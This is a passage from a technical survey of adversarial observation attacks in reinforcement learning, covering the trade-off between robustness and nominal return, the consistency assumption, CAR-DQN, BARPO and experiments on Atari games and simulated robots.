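Zhang and colleagues also show that the adversary can reduce a policy's return by at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in a state and in any false state the adversary may show in its place. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the constant is about 19,800. No loss can exceed 200, so the bound is informative only if this distance is below about 0.01. It still suggests a practical method: penalising the policy during training for acting differently in neighbouring states. A policy that ignores its observations loses nothing to the adversary, although its return may be low.

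### An example with no single best policy

The example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it moves out of state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. At $\gamma=0.99$, the optimal policy moves out of state 1 and stays in the other two, which gives a return of 100 from every state.

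The adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one. Against the optimal policy, it shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The agent then always takes the wrong action and receives no reward.

To find the best worst-case return, we only need to consider policies that ignore the observation. The adversary can always show the same state, which reduces any policy to a fixed probability $p$ of staying. No policy can therefore guarantee a higher return than the best fixed $p$ guarantees.

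| Probability of staying | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Return from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that starts in state 1 does best by staying about 90% of the time. If it starts in state 2 or 3, it does best by always staying, but that policy earns nothing from state 1. So no policy is best from all three states, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every state. The agent may also have to randomise, since no deterministic policy guarantees more than 33.7 from state 1.

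This result concerns starting states and does not by itself imply that robustness conflicts with nominal return. Once the distribution over starting states is fixed, each policy has a single worst-case return, and with finitely many states and actions, some policy maximizes it. If the agent always starts in state 2, there is no trade-off, because staying forever maximizes both nominal and worst-case return. If it always starts in state 1, the price of robustness is $100-60.7=39.3$ and the cost of fragility is 60.7. If all three starting states are equally likely, a policy that stays with probability $p$ has a return of $100(1+p)/3$. Always staying is then robust-optimal, and the price of robustness is 33.3.

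Most of this loss arises because the policy can use only the latest observation. An agent that remembers it started in state 1 can earn 100 by moving once and then staying, whatever the adversary shows. An agent that doesn't know where it started but sees its rewards can earn at least 99 by staying once and moving only if that earned nothing. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire et al., 2025) applies a related idea by defining its training objective on the agent's beliefs about the true state.

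### When the optimal policy is also robust-optimal

The theorem in the 2024 paper by Li and colleagues has three premises:

- The states form a closed and bounded region of $d$-dimensional space, and the number of actions is finite.
- The adversary may replace the true state $s$ with any state within distance $\varepsilon$ of it.
- Every state that the adversary may show has the same best action as the true state, or the same set of best actions if several tie: $\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$ for every $\hat s$ in $B(s)$.

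Li and colleagues call the third premise the consistency assumption of policy. Under these premises, the policy that takes the action with the largest $Q^*$ is robust-optimal from every state.

When the agent sees $\hat s$, it takes an action that is best in $\hat s$, and by the third premise this action is also best in the true state $s$. The agent therefore acts optimally at every step whatever the adversary shows it, so its worst-case return equals its nominal return. No other policy can have a higher worst-case return, because the adversary can always do nothing, and in that case no policy has a higher return than the optimal one. The price of robustness and the cost of fragility are therefore both zero.

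Li and colleagues reach this result through a modified Bellman update, the consistent adversarial robust operator:

$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\left[\min_{\hat s\in B(s')}Q\left(s',\ \arg\max_b Q(\hat s,b)\right)\right]$$

The agent picks the action $b$ that looks best in the false state $\hat s$, and the update uses that action's value in the true state $s'$. Under the consistency assumption, every action the adversary can induce is optimal in $s'$, so the minimum equals the ordinary maximum and $Q^*$ is a fixed point.

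The operator is not a contraction, so the usual convergence argument fails. If two actions have nearly equal values in $\hat s$, a tiny change in $Q$ can switch which one the agent picks, and their values in $s'$ may be very different.

The three-state example violates the third premise, since the best action is to move in state 1 and to stay in the others. A later paper turns the premise into part of the definition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, restrict the adversary to the "intrinsic" neighbourhood

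$$B^*(s)=\left\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\right\}$$

The theorem then holds without a separate assumption, but for a weaker adversary, the intrinsic one. In the three-state example, this adversary can still swap states 2 and 3 but can no longer disguise state 1. The optimal policy's worst-case return is 100 against the intrinsic adversary and 0 against the original one. Whether the theorem applies to the original problem still depends on how much the two adversaries' neighbourhoods differ.

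Even where the theorem applies, trained networks often remain fragile because training stops at some other policy, as Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*.

### How often a small error changes the best action

Taken literally, the consistency assumption is very strong. If the state space is connected, like a box, then a chain of steps shorter than $\varepsilon$ links any two states. The assumption requires the best action to stay the same at each step, so the same action is best everywhere and the agent doesn't need to observe anything.

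Li and colleagues argue that real tasks satisfy the assumption except in rare states, with a total volume of around $\varepsilon^d$. They prove that every exception lies within $\varepsilon$ of either a state where two actions tie for best or a point from a set of zero volume where $Q^*$ jumps. The volume of the exceptions depends on how many ties there are.

The appendix of the 2024 paper derives the $\varepsilon^d$ bound only for a continuous $Q^*$ with finitely many ties, which is a narrow case. If different actions are best in two regions, every path between those regions must pass through a tie because $Q^*$ is continuous. In two or more dimensions, finitely many points cannot block every path through a box, so the ties usually form a curve or a surface. With only finitely many ties, a single action would be best everywhere except perhaps at those points.

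The states within $\varepsilon$ of a surface have a volume of order $\varepsilon$ in any dimension. If a straight line divides a unit square into two regions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the exceptions fill 2% of the square. The states within the same distance of a single point would fill only 0.03%. In the same paper, Li and colleagues use an example for a theorem about errors in $Q$ that also has a boundary between two actions. In that example, states with a total length of about $2\varepsilon$ remain vulnerable however accurate $Q$ becomes.

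A high dimension can even make the problem worse. Suppose the observations are 84 by 84 greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the adversary may change every pixel by 1/255. If the best action depends on whether the average brightness is above one half, the adversary can push about 75% of images with independent, uniformly random pixels across that threshold.

Real game images are very different from random ones, but they may suit the theorem for another reason. A game produces only certain images, and two that call for different actions probably differ by many grey levels in some pixels. If the adversary can change each pixel by only one level, an agent could in principle recover the true image. The state space is then a set of separate points, with no chain of small steps connecting them.

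The results on four Atari games fit this explanation. Li and colleagues trained a robust agent to reduce its largest errors on images altered by up to 1/255 per pixel, then attacked it with a gradient-based search for harmful changes.

| Game | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent, attacked | Robust agent | Robust agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
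| BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,307 | 1,243 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,700 | 43,286 |

Without an attack, the robust agent scored at most 1% below the ordinary one, so robust training probably lowers normal performance little, if at all, in these games. However, the robust agent started from an ordinary network that had already trained for 6 million steps and then trained for 4.5 million more, which may explain part of its gain in RoadRunner. The attack may also have missed the most harmful changes, in which case the true worst-case returns are lower.

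### Continuous actions

Many robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the force of a motor, and the best action shifts slightly with every change in the state, so two nearby states almost never have exactly the same best action. If every state has a different one, the intrinsic neighbourhood $B^*(s)$ contains only $s$, so the adversary cannot change the observation and the theorem holds trivially.

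The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues assumes a finite set of actions in its analysis of the optimal policy, so its theory does not fill this gap. It cites continuous control tasks as cases where $Q^*$ is continuous, but it handles continuous actions only through an adapted training algorithm and experiments on simulated robots.

A small price of robustness can remain when actions are continuous. For example, a robot arm has to stop as close as possible to a wall, with a penalty of 1 for each millimetre short and 10 for each millimetre too far. Its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 millimetre in either direction. The optimal policy moves the arm by exactly the measured distance, so the penalty is 0 if the sensor is right and 10 in the worst case. The robust-optimal policy stops 0.82 millimetres earlier, so the penalty is 0.82 if the sensor is right and 1.82 if it is off by a full millimetre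 in either direction. The price of robustness is therefore 0.82 and the cost of fragility is 8.18.

### A bound for smooth values

Both gaps in this example shrink in proportion to the sensor error. A similar limit holds in general if values change smoothly with the state, and it needs neither the consistency assumption nor a finite set of actions. Suppose that $Q^*$ is Lipschitz in the state with constant $L$, which means that for every action

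$$|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(\hat s,a)|\le L\,\|s-\hat s\|$$

Let $a^*$ be the best action in the true state $s$, and let $\hat a$ be the best action in the false state $\hat s$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ away. The agent sees $\hat s$ and takes $\hat a$. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,\hat a)-L\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,a^*)-L\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a^*)-2L\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz condition, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ is the best action in $\hat s$. One false observation therefore reduces the expected return by at most $2L\varepsilon$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

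If the adversary interferes at every step, these losses add up in the same way as those from errors in a learned $Q$. The total loss $D$ from any state then satisfies

$$D\le\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The price of robustness and the cost of fragility never sum to more than the optimal policy's loss, so the bound on that loss also bounds their sum. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 0.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so the trade-off is negligible. The 2025 paper's convergence result for the operator $\mathcal T$ contains a term of the same form. In smooth environments, repeated updates end within a distance of $Q^*$ proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

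The bound also explains why a boundary between two actions may matter little. At a distance $x$ from a tie, an agent that picks the wrong one of the two tied actions loses at most $2Lx$. The vulnerable states take up a volume of order $\varepsilon$, and the loss in each is at most of order $\varepsilon$. If the agent visits all regions about equally often, its average loss per step is only of order $\varepsilon^2$.

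The bound is of little use near a cliff. If a step forward is worth 100 less at the edge than one centimetre further back, $L$ is at least 100 per centimetre, and the bound allows a loss of 200 in a single step for a position error of one centimetre. Contacts have a similar effect, because the same motor command can have very different results depending on whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, even though the two positions differ by less than a millimetre.

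### Two states that need opposite actions

The clearest case of a lasting trade-off between robustness and optimality is when the agent can confuse two states that require opposite actions. Suppose the agent decides once, and states A and B are equally likely. Option 1 gives a reward of 10 in A and 0 in B, option 2 gives 0 in A and 10 in B, and option 3 gives 6 in both. The adversary can make either state look like the other.

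The optimal policy takes option 1 when it sees A and option 2 when it sees B. Its nominal return is 10 and its worst-case return is 0. The adversary can show A every time, which leaves the agent with no information. Options 1 and 2 are then each worth 5 on average and option 3 is worth 6, so the best worst-case return is 6 and the robust-optimal policy always takes option 3. The price of robustness is therefore 4 and the cost of fragility is 6.

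More training cannot change these figures. They are consistent with the Lipschitz bound. A and B are at most $\varepsilon$ apart and the value of option 1 differs by 10 between them, so $L$ is at least $10/\varepsilon$ and the bound is at least 20.

With better information, the agent can be robust without giving up reward. If it gets three readings and the adversary can falsify only one, it can follow the majority and earn 10 in both states. The best choice also depends on the type of noise. If the readings are swapped at random with probability $q$, following a single reading earns $10(1-q)$ on average, which is more than option 3 earns when $q$ is below 0.4.

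### Capping the loss of nominal return

When robustness unavoidably lowers nominal return, a designer may want to decide in advance how much loss to accept. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao et al., 2024) proposes a method for this. Its objectives are lexicographic, meaning that they have a strict order. Nominal return comes first, and robustness decides only among policies whose nominal return is good enough.

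They describe sensor noise by the probability $T(y\mid x)$ that the agent measures state $y$ when the true state is $x$. The noise turns a policy $\pi$ into a blurred policy $\pi_T$, which takes action $a$ in state $x$ with probability $\sum_yT(y\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid y)$. The robustness regret is the return lost to this blurring, and the task is to minimise it under a cap $\tau$ on the nominal return given up:

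$$\min_\pi\ \left[J_0(\pi)-J_0(\pi_T)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_0(\pi_{\text{opt}})-J_0(\pi)\le\tau$$

The order of the objectives matters because low regret does not imply high return. In the example with states A and B, always taking option 1 has zero regret but earns only 5, which is less than option 3 earns under any noise. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same work, also notes that a policy can have zero regret without ignoring its observations. For instance, if two actions are optimal in every state, noise may change which one the agent takes but not what it earns.

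Suppose the noise always swaps A and B. With $\tau=1$, the best policy follows its observation 75% of the time and takes option 3 otherwise. Its return is 9 nominally and 1.5 under the noise, so its regret is 7.5. The regret falls to zero only at $\tau=4$, which allows the full loss in nominal return that robustness requires. Capping this loss therefore guarantees a minimum nominal return but not any particular degree of robustness.

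The training algorithm alternates between the two objectives by varying the weight on nominal return, which grows when the return is below the permitted level and shrinks when it is above. The robustness objective penalises the policy for acting differently in a visited state and in a noisy copy of that state. Since the designer may not know the real noise $T$, the algorithm uses artificial noise that leaves only policies that ignore their observations unchanged. Real noise also leaves these policies unchanged, so moving towards them should make the agent less sensitive to any kind of noise.

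Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the method converges within the cap if the underlying training algorithm converges. But if ordinary training reaches only a local optimum, the cap applies relative to that optimum, so the true loss of nominal return can exceed $\tau$.

The experiments used three grid tasks, two with lava and one with moving obstacles, and set the cap at about 1% of the return. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which has no cap. Each figure is the score of the median agent among ten.

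| Task | Disturbance | Ordinary training | Capped loss | Uncapped penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap | random noise | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap | adversary | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | none | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing | random noise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing | adversary | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles | none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
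| DynamicObstacles | random noise | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| DynamicObstacles | adversary | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Capped agents trained with the same type of noise did best under random noise, and those trained with a different type still beat the uncapped penalty in all three tasks. The uncapped penalty gave more protection against an adversary. In LavaCrossing, it achieved 0.82 under attack, compared with 0.50 for the capped method, but it lowered the score without noise by 0.07 rather than 0.02. The choice between them depends on whether the designer expects a faulty sensor or an attacker. The scores come from trained neural networks, so they do not show how much of the 0.07 an exactly robust-optimal policy would also lose.

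## Neural networks that stop at fragile or low-return policies

In Pong, Li and colleagues' robust agent got the top score with and without an attack, while their ordinary agent got it only without one. Ordinary training had therefore stopped at a fragile policy, even though another policy had the same nominal return and withstood the attack. On simulated robots, robust training often fails in the opposite way, stopping at a policy that withstands attacks but has a far lower return than is possible.

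These failures have two main explanations. First, learned values can be accurate on average and still contain errors that an adversary can exploit. Second, when training follows a gradient, a strong adversary can keep it from reaching the best policy.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose an agent starts at a random point on a one-metre track and chooses once whether to walk to the left or right end. Its reward is 1 minus the distance it walks in metres. At $x$ metres from the left end, walking left earns $1-x$ and walking right earns $x$. The optimal policy picks the nearer end and earns 0.75 on average. The adversary can shift the reported position by up to 1 centimetre.

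If the learned values are exact, the adversary can mislead the agent only within 1 centimetre of the middle. The two ends are worth almost the same there, so the attack lowers the average return by just 0.0002.

Now suppose the values are exact except in 50 narrow strips, centred at 1, 3, 5, ..., 99 centimetres. Each strip is a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and inside it the learned value of the farther end is too high by 1. The strips cover 0.005% of the track, so the average error is 0.00005 and the nominal return hardly changes. But every point on the track is within 1 centimetre of a strip, so the adversary can always report a position inside one, which sends the agent to the farther end. The average return then falls to 0.25, the lowest possible for any policy.

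The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues proves a general version of this for its own example. The proof measures the distance between a learned $Q$ and the true $Q^*$ by the $p$-norm, which raises each error to the power $p$, adds the results over all states and takes the $p$-th root. Setting $p=1$ corresponds to the average error, and $p=2$ to the root-mean-square error. For every finite $p$ and every distance $\delta>0$, there is a $Q$ within $\delta$ of $Q^*$ that picks a wrong action in only a tiny share of states, yet almost every state has a harmful false observation within reach.

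In the same example, this cannot happen if the error is small in the maximum norm, which is the largest error in any state. If the largest error is $\delta$, the vulnerable states have a total length of about $2\varepsilon$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is again the size of the observation error. On the track, a largest error of 0.005 leaves at most 3 centimetres vulnerable, and the attack can lower the average return by at most 0.00045.

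This protection extends to any task where $Q^*$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$. The earlier argument for exact values showed that one false observation costs at most $2L\varepsilon$. If the agent uses a learned $Q$ with a largest error of $\delta$, comparing two actions in the false state adds an error of at most $\delta$ for each, so the bound becomes

$$2L\varepsilon+2\delta$$

No such bound holds for the average error.

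The theorem shows that fragile value functions with small average errors exist, but not that training produces them. It does suggest why training might fail to remove them. On the track, only one sampled position in 20,000 falls inside a strip, so correcting the strips would barely change the average error that training reduces. An agent's nominal return doesn't reveal the fragility either.

### Training on the largest error

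The true $Q^*$ is unknown during training, so an algorithm cannot measure its distance from $Q^*$ directly. It can estimate the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman optimality equation. Write $TQ$ for the right-hand side. Since $TQ^*=Q^*$ and $T$ shrinks the largest difference by the factor $\gamma$,

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\|Q-TQ\|_\infty+\|TQ-TQ^*\|_\infty\le\|Q-TQ\|_\infty+\gamma\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty$$

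and therefore

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\|Q-TQ\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

If the largest Bellman error is small, $Q$ is guaranteed to be close to $Q^*$ everywhere, although at $\gamma=0.99$ the distance can be 100 times that error. Li and colleagues prove that a small average Bellman error does not, in general, guarantee that $Q$ is close to $Q^*$.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns $Q$ from sampled transitions, and its standard training loss is an average. Li and colleagues designed a variant called CAR-DQN (for "consistent adversarial robust") that approximates the largest error instead. For each sampled transition from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ with action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$, it searches for the false observation with the largest error:

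$$e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\left|r_i+\gamma\max_bQ(s_i',b)-Q(\hat s,a_i)\right|$$

On the track, every trial of the farther end would now reveal an error of about 1, because a strip is always within reach.

The correct target for $Q(\hat s,a_i)$ is the reward and next value that the agent would get from $\hat s$. The agent is in $s_i$ and cannot observe these, so CAR-DQN uses the target for $s_i$ instead. If rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state, the resulting error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. Where two neighbouring states have very different values, this substitution pushes the network towards giving them similar values, and so away from $Q^*$.

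The algorithm then combines the errors in a batch of transitions with the weights

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(e_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j\exp(e_j/\lambda)}$$

A $\lambda$ close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the largest error in the batch, while a very large $\lambda$ weights all transitions equally. The main experiments with this version used $\lambda=1$.

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of norm matters by training some agents on the average absolute error, some on the average squared error and others with CAR-DQN. In the table, the first number is the score without an attack, and the second is the score when a gradient-based search changes each pixel by up to 1/255.

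| Game | Average absolute error | Average squared error | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 / 27.0 | 1,314.5 / 18.5 | 1,356.0 / 1,356.5 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

CAR-DQN withstood the attack in all four games and had the lower nominal score only in Freeway, by 0.6 points. The Freeway agent trained on squared errors is an exception to the pattern because it scored poorly but lost almost nothing to the attack.

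This comparison changes two things at once, however, because CAR-DQN both gives more weight to large errors within a batch and searches for false observations around each state. In a further experiment that kept the search but weighted all transitions equally, the agents still scored 20.7, 30.9, 1,316 and 36,760 under attack, so most of the protection came from the search. The unequal weights mattered mainly in RoadRunner, where too much emphasis on the largest error also hurt. An agent that learned only from the worst transition in each batch scored about 25,000 there, with or without the attack, probably because it wasted most of its data.

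Scores under attack can also overstate robustness if the attack is weak. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested another robust agent on Freeway with pixel changes of the same size. The agent scored 33.1 against a gradient-based search but only 18.5 against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. CAR-DQN was not tested against this learned attacker. However, for the agents in the table, Li and colleagues were able to prove in 95% to 98% of frames that no permitted change to the image could alter the agent's preferred action. This is stronger evidence than a failed attack because it does not depend on how well the attacker searches.

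### What gradient training guarantees

CAR-DQN works only with a finite set of actions. Robots with continuous actions usually learn through policy gradients, which can converge to a stationary point that is far from optimal.

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li and colleagues analyse robust training of this kind against false observations. At each update, an adversary searches for the false observations that lower the return most, and the policy then takes a gradient step against them. Over $K$ updates, the average squared gradient of the worst-case return satisfies

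$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\left[\|\nabla J_{\mathcal U}(\pi_k)\|^2\right]\le4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}}+c\,\delta$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, $\Delta$ is the difference between the best worst-case return and the initial worst-case return, $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change, and $\delta$ measures how far the adversary's search falls short of the most harmful choice. The constant $c$ depends on the task and the policy.

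Running a hundred times as many updates makes the first term ten times smaller. The second term remains unless the adversary also improves. Even if both terms vanish, the policy is only guaranteed to approach stationary points of the worst-case return, and the bound does not limit how far below the optimum those points can be. Ordinary policy gradients have a similar guarantee for the nominal return.

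The proof also assumes that the adversary's search problem is locally strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. This may not hold for a neural network's inputs, so for real agents the result suggests what to expect but does not guarantee it.

### A trap with two states

A small problem from the same paper shows how robust training can get stuck even when there is no trade-off. In state 1, action 1 gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.3, while action 2 gives −0.1 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.01. In state 2, both actions give 0.5, and the agent stays there with probability 0.8 under action 1 and 0.01 under action 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and an episode is equally likely to start in either state.

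The optimal policy always takes action 1, accepting a larger penalty in state 1 to reach the better state sooner. The adversary can show the agent either state at any time, but it cannot lower this policy's return because the policy takes the same action in both. The optimal policy is therefore also robust-optimal.

| Policy | Probability of action 1 in state 1 | Probability of action 1 in state 2 | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
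|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Action 1 only in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Action 1 only in state 1 | 1 | 0 | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Suppose training starts from "always action 2". Ordinary training first raises the probability of action 1 in state 2, which lifts the nominal return from −0.65 towards 0.22. Once the agent stays in state 2 long enough, getting there is worth the penalty. Training then also raises the probability of action 1 in state 1 and reaches the optimal policy.

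Robust training cannot follow this path. If the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.1 in state 2 and never in state 1, its nominal return rises from −0.65 to −0.62. But the adversary can swap the two observations, so that the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.1 in state 1 and never in state 2. The worst-case return then drops to −0.82, so the gradient moves the policy back.

The agent can avoid this loop by taking action 1 with the same probability $t$ in both states, which leaves the adversary nothing to exploit. But as $t$ increases, the return first falls from −0.65 at $t=0$ to −0.94 at about $t=0.34$. It gets back to −0.65 only at about $t=0.63$ and reaches 1.03 at $t=1$. Small gradient steps cannot cross this dip. "Always action 2" is therefore a local maximum of the worst-case return, and about a third of all starting policies end there.

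Li and colleagues describe the problem using the set of policies that lose nothing to the adversary. In this example, the set has two parts that touch at a single point, where the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.78 in both states. The poor policy lies in one part and the optimal policy in the other. They argue that strong adversaries divide the landscape similarly in larger problems, so training gets trapped in robust regions with low returns.

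In this problem, ordinary training reaches the optimal policy from every starting policy, and that policy is also perfectly robust. Whenever robust training ends in the trap, its policy has a lower return and is less robust. The example explains how robust training can reduce nominal return without improving robustness, but it does not explain why ordinary agents are fragile. The evidence for that comes from experiments with neural networks.

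### Robots under six attacks

The main experiments used four simulated robots from a standard test suite: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the running HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. All agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The adversary could show the robot any observation within a fixed distance of the true one.

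The researchers tested the agents against six attacks. One adds random noise. Another uses the agent's value estimates to find harmful observations, and a third looks for the observation that most changes the agent's action. A fourth learns a more reliable value function and uses it to guide the attack. The last two train an attacker by reinforcement learning, which takes much more computation.

For each method, they trained 17 agents and ran the first four attacks on all of them. They ran the two learned attacks only on the median agent, judged by returns with and without attacks. Each figure below is that agent's average over 50 episodes. "Worst measured" means its lowest average return under any of the six attacks, so its true worst-case return may be lower.

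| Robot | Ordinary: nominal | Ordinary: worst measured | Robust: nominal | Robust: worst measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the nominal return by 32% on Hopper, about 55% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant, but it raised the worst measured return on every robot, most of all on Ant. Taken at face value, both the loss in nominal return and the gain in the worst measured return are large.

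The robust Hopper agent's average return rose from 2,101 to 3,156 under one of the attacks, which used the agent's value estimates to choose false observations. An agent that acts on systematically altered observations is following another policy in the same environment, so the agent had not found the best policy for undisturbed conditions, and a small change to its inputs was enough to produce a better one. This alone does not prove that robust training failed at its own objective, since a policy that is optimal under attack may have a low return without attacks. A stronger test is to look for a policy that does better both with and without attacks.

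The length of training may also have contributed to the losses. The agents for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah trained for 2 million steps. The permitted size of the disturbance grew steadily over the first three quarters of training, so the agents had only about 500,000 steps to adapt to the full disturbance.

### A milder adversary

If the strongest adversary creates the traps, a weaker one might leave a path to better policies. The bilevel method in the same paper, called BARPO, keeps an adversary in the training loop but gives it a different aim. In each state, it picks the false observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most:

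$$\nu(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The agent then learns to get a high return when it acts on $\nu(s)$. "Bilevel" refers to the two separate objectives, since the agent maximises return while the adversary maximises the change in behaviour. If the adversary minimised the return instead, the method would be standard robust training, and if it never changed the observation, the method would be ordinary training.

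This adversary may choose a change that does little harm, or even one that helps. Li and colleagues prove that, for small changes found by a gradient-based attack, the loss in return is at least roughly proportional to the divergence, so a large divergence indicates real damage under these conditions. The result gives no upper bound on the loss, so an observation that changes the action probabilities only slightly could still do the most harm.

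In the two-state problem, the milder adversary removes the trap. Whenever the agent treats the two states differently, showing it the other state changes its behaviour most, so the adversary always swaps the observations. The agent then faces the ordinary problem with the labels exchanged. Starting from "always action 2", it first learns to take action 1 when it sees state 1, because it is then really in state 2, and later learns to take action 1 when it sees state 2. It ends at "always action 1", which is optimal whether or not the adversary swaps the observations. The nominal return falls as low as −2.09 along the way, but the return the algorithm maximises rises throughout.

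The researchers tested the milder adversary on the robots, both alone and combined with the ordinary training objective. Each cell lists the nominal return, followed by the worst measured return.

| Robot | Strongest adversary | Milder adversary | Milder adversary plus ordinary objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
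| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The milder adversary alone improved both returns on all four robots. The difference was even larger on a simulated humanoid, which has 348 numbers in its observation and is much harder to control. Training against the strongest adversary gave a nominal return of 551, while training against the milder one gave 6,177. The humanoid agents faced only the first four attacks, and the lowest return of the agent trained against the milder adversary was 5,871.

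### How much of the loss is inherent

If the worst measured returns are close to the true worst-case returns, the improvements under the milder adversary show that standard robust training had not found robust-optimal policies. The evidence is convincing for Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, where the worst measured return rose by between 1,000 and 2,300, but the gain of 36 on Hopper is too small to mean much. Most of the nominal return that robust training gave up on the other three robots was therefore a failure of optimisation, since the agents could recover it while becoming more robust.

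The results in the last column are harder to interpret because the ordinary term changes the objective. Adding it to the milder adversary raised the nominal return by 445 on Walker2d and 1,218 on HalfCheetah, but lowered the worst measured return by 774 and 156, respectively. On these two tasks, the agent may simply have traded some of its worst-case return for a higher nominal return. On Hopper and Ant, both returns rose, which suggests that the ordinary term also helped the optimiser.

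Adding the ordinary objective to training with the strongest adversary also recovers most of the nominal return, but it gives less protection than adding it to training with the milder adversary. On HalfCheetah, the combination with the strongest adversary had a nominal return of 4,997, slightly above the 4,837 in the table. On Ant, its worst measured return was 1,185, compared with 2,825 for the combination with the milder adversary.

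Without attacks, the best BARPO agent still earned 357 (7%) less than the ordinary agent on Ant and 211 (4%) less on HalfCheetah. Robustness may require some loss of return, or these differences could disappear with better training. They could also understate the loss, because the ordinary agents may not have been optimal. On Hopper, Walker2d and the humanoid, BARPO had a higher nominal return than ordinary training, so ordinary training had not reached the optimum. On HalfCheetah, Liang and colleagues report a nominal return of 7,117 for an ordinary PPO agent from a different training setup. If the two setups are comparable, the ordinary agent in the 2026 study, with a return of 5,048, was far from optimal, and the gap between the BARPO agent and the best policy is at least 2,280 instead of 211.

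Even the best agents lost between a fifth and almost two thirds of their return under the worst measured attack, except for the HalfCheetah agent trained with only the milder adversary, which lost 8%. No one knows how much of the remaining loss a perfect training algorithm would remove. The alignment theorem does not answer this question, because the robots have continuous actions and the attacks could use any observation within the permitted distance.

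### Varying the weight on the worst case

An earlier experiment by Liang and colleagues tried to map the trade-off directly. Their method, WocaR (for "worst-case-aware robust" reinforcement learning), trains a second value function for the return under attack. Let $A(s,\pi)$ be the set of actions that the adversary can induce in state $s$ by showing the policy a false observation. The second value function then satisfies

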